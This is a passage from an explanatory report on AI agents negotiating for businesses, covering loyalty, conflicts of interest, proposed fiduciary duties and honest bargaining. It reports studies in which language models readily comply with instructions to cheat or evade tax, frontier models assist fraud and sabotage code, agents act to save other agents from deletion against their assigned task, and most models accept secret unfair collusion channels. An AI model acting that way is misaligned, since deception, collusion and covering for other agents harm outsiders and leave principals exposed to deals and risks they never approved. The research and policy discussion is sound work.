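When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked this of machines more often than of human agents. Human and machine agents differed far more in whether they complied. About half of the human agents refused when the instructions called for full cheating, although the researchers paid them to comply. GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved similarly. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating in strong terms worked best, but it usually did not eliminate cheating, and such a ban has to be written for each task.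 A version of the experiment about tax evasion gave similar results.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but more recent models still fail in this way in some tests and in the opposite way in others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models, some assisting fraud and some sabotaging code. A firm that replaces a human buyer with an agent may therefore lose an employee who would have refused to lie and still not get an agent that always obeys.

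Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that delegation encouraged cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Cooperating in that game also protects the delegator's own money, which lying about a die does not. The same paper cites an experiment with human agents, from before language models existed, in which people who had money to share tended to choose the agents who would give away the least.

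The other side does not appear to resent a principal simply for choosing to delegate. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people were about as generous when their partner had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had taken over at random.

### Whom else the agent may serve

A's agent works for A, but one company trained its model and another may run the service. Suppose the company running the service earns a fee from the supplier on every order a customer places alone, and the agent recommends leaving the pool. A cannot easily tell whether the fee influenced this advice, because leaving the pool is sometimes the right decision.

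Genasci Smith and colleagues see the same conflict in Amazon's shopping agents, which can buy from competing websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Customers do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that telling customers about the conflict would not solve it, because customers still could not see which options the agent had passed over.

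The brief would therefore place a duty of loyalty on developers, which train the models, and deployers, which offer the agents to users. Such a duty makes them fiduciaries, meaning that they must put the user's interests ahead of their own within the task. It would involve at least four obligations:

- They must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
- They must not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user's interests.
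- They must get informed consent before using data from the task for anything else, such as advertising or training models.
- They must get the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions, for instance in finance.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to create this duty, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They want Congress to legislate, starting with consumer services in sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personality and could not pay damages.

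Enforcement would be hard because, as the brief concedes, users cannot see this kind of steering and usually lose too little to sue. Regulators would have to look for it, perhaps by giving an agent the same task with and without a commission and comparing its recommendations.

A developer may also have customers on both sides of a negotiation. A lawyer would normally refuse to act for both sides of a dispute, but the developer of a popular model can hardly turn away everyone who might bargain with an existing customer. It can keep the two customers' information separate and avoid favouring either, but it cannot promise each the best possible result at the other's expense. "Best interests" would therefore have to mean something narrower for a developer than for a lawyer.

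It could also be unfair to hold a developer responsible for a commission that only the deployer knew about. And if lawmakers required consent too often, users might block good offers, as the chip traders seem to have done. To avoid this, the brief limits the requirement to high-stakes actions.

These objections are much weaker against a ban on hidden commissions than against a general duty to serve the user's best interests. A can also put such a ban into its contract with the provider now, and may have to, since the proposed law is meant for consumers.

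Things other than money can also divide an agent's loyalty. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents, without being told to, acted to save other agents from deletion, even when this conflicted with their assigned task. If A's agent went easy on B's agent for a similar reason, a rule about commissions would not help A.

### Secret alliances between agents

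An agent could also join an alliance without its principal's knowledge. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would accept a secret advantage over the other players. In four-player games, they offered an agent either a private message channel or strategic hints to share with one partner. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the arrangement took effect only if its chosen partner also agreed.

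Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, and their refusals depended on the offer's wording. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Raising ethical concerns in the offer reduced acceptance, to at most 16% among the larger models.

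Small open-weight models then used the tools effectively. In a bluffing card game, partners with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Nearly three quarters of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other.

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout, which is debatable for the neutral wording because A and C would ordinarily negotiate through a private channel. Most models also accepted after being told the tool was unfair, which is more worrying. Some may have treated the tool as within the rules because the offer came from the game's designer. When the researchers removed that detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52%, but the rates of most other models that had accepted the original offer hardly changed.

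The agents had no principals and had been told to win, which the secret alliance helped them do. The experiment therefore measures their willingness to harm outsiders, not disloyalty. In business, the same behaviour could still hurt the principal. If firm A's agent and a competitor's agent secretly agreed on the prices their firms charge customers, A could face an investigation over a deal none of its managers knew about.

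A can forbid its agent to use any channel that A cannot read, and require it to enter every agreement in the commitment record. A should then test the agent with an ordinary-sounding offer to join a cartel, because a real recruiter would have no reason to call the cartel unfair.

### Pressing the principal's case honestly

Colliander, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how hard an agent should push. The company has been asking them how lawyers pursue a client's interests in negotiations while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The account comes from two unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment.

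Some evidence suggests that ruthlessness gains the principal little. Colliander notes that in Anthropic's book-trading experiment, some agents had instructions to be ruthless and others to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Haiku, the company's cheapest model, to the stronger Opus made about six times as much difference. In Vaccaro's negotiations, warm agents consistently did better than cold ones.

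Book trading is a favourable case because people with different tastes can all gain from a swap. When A and the supplier argue over a price, one side's gain is largely the other's loss, and in the conquest game, agents allowed to deceive won more often than those without special instructions. Still, a principal that worries mainly about how aggressive its agent is may overlook its ability, and an entirely loyal agent can do badly for its principal if it is weak. In Anthropic's earlier classified-ads market, people with stronger models got better deals, and the participants did not notice the difference.

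Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human intermediaries. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may also need certification, along with a test of whether each agent has understood its client. That test would matter more to A than certification, because an agent could be certified without knowing whom A now regards as a friend.

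A's agent can be loyal to A without lying. It can ask for more than A needs, refuse to reveal A's minimum and stay silent about other offers. It should not invent a rival bid or promise C an order that A has decided not to place. If a manager tells it to do either, it should refuse and tell the manager that it has refused, so that A can reconsider or send a person instead.

Under this rule, A may sometimes pay more, because the supplier can bluff and A's agent never lies. But the rule can also make the agent's true statements more credible. When the agent says that A has an offer of 35 elsewhere, the supplier has reason to believe it, provided that the supplier knows the rule and has some evidence that the agent follows it, such as a record of past statements that turned out to be true.

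An honest statement can also become false when circumstances change. Suppose the agent tells C on Monday that the supplier has made A no private offer, and on Tuesday the supplier makes one. If the agent says nothing, C will keep relying on Monday's answer, but correcting it would reveal something A may want to keep secret. The agent can avoid this problem by declining from the start to discuss other offers. It then has to decline every time C asks, even when there is no offer and saying so would reassure C. Otherwise C would soon learn that a refusal means there is an offer.
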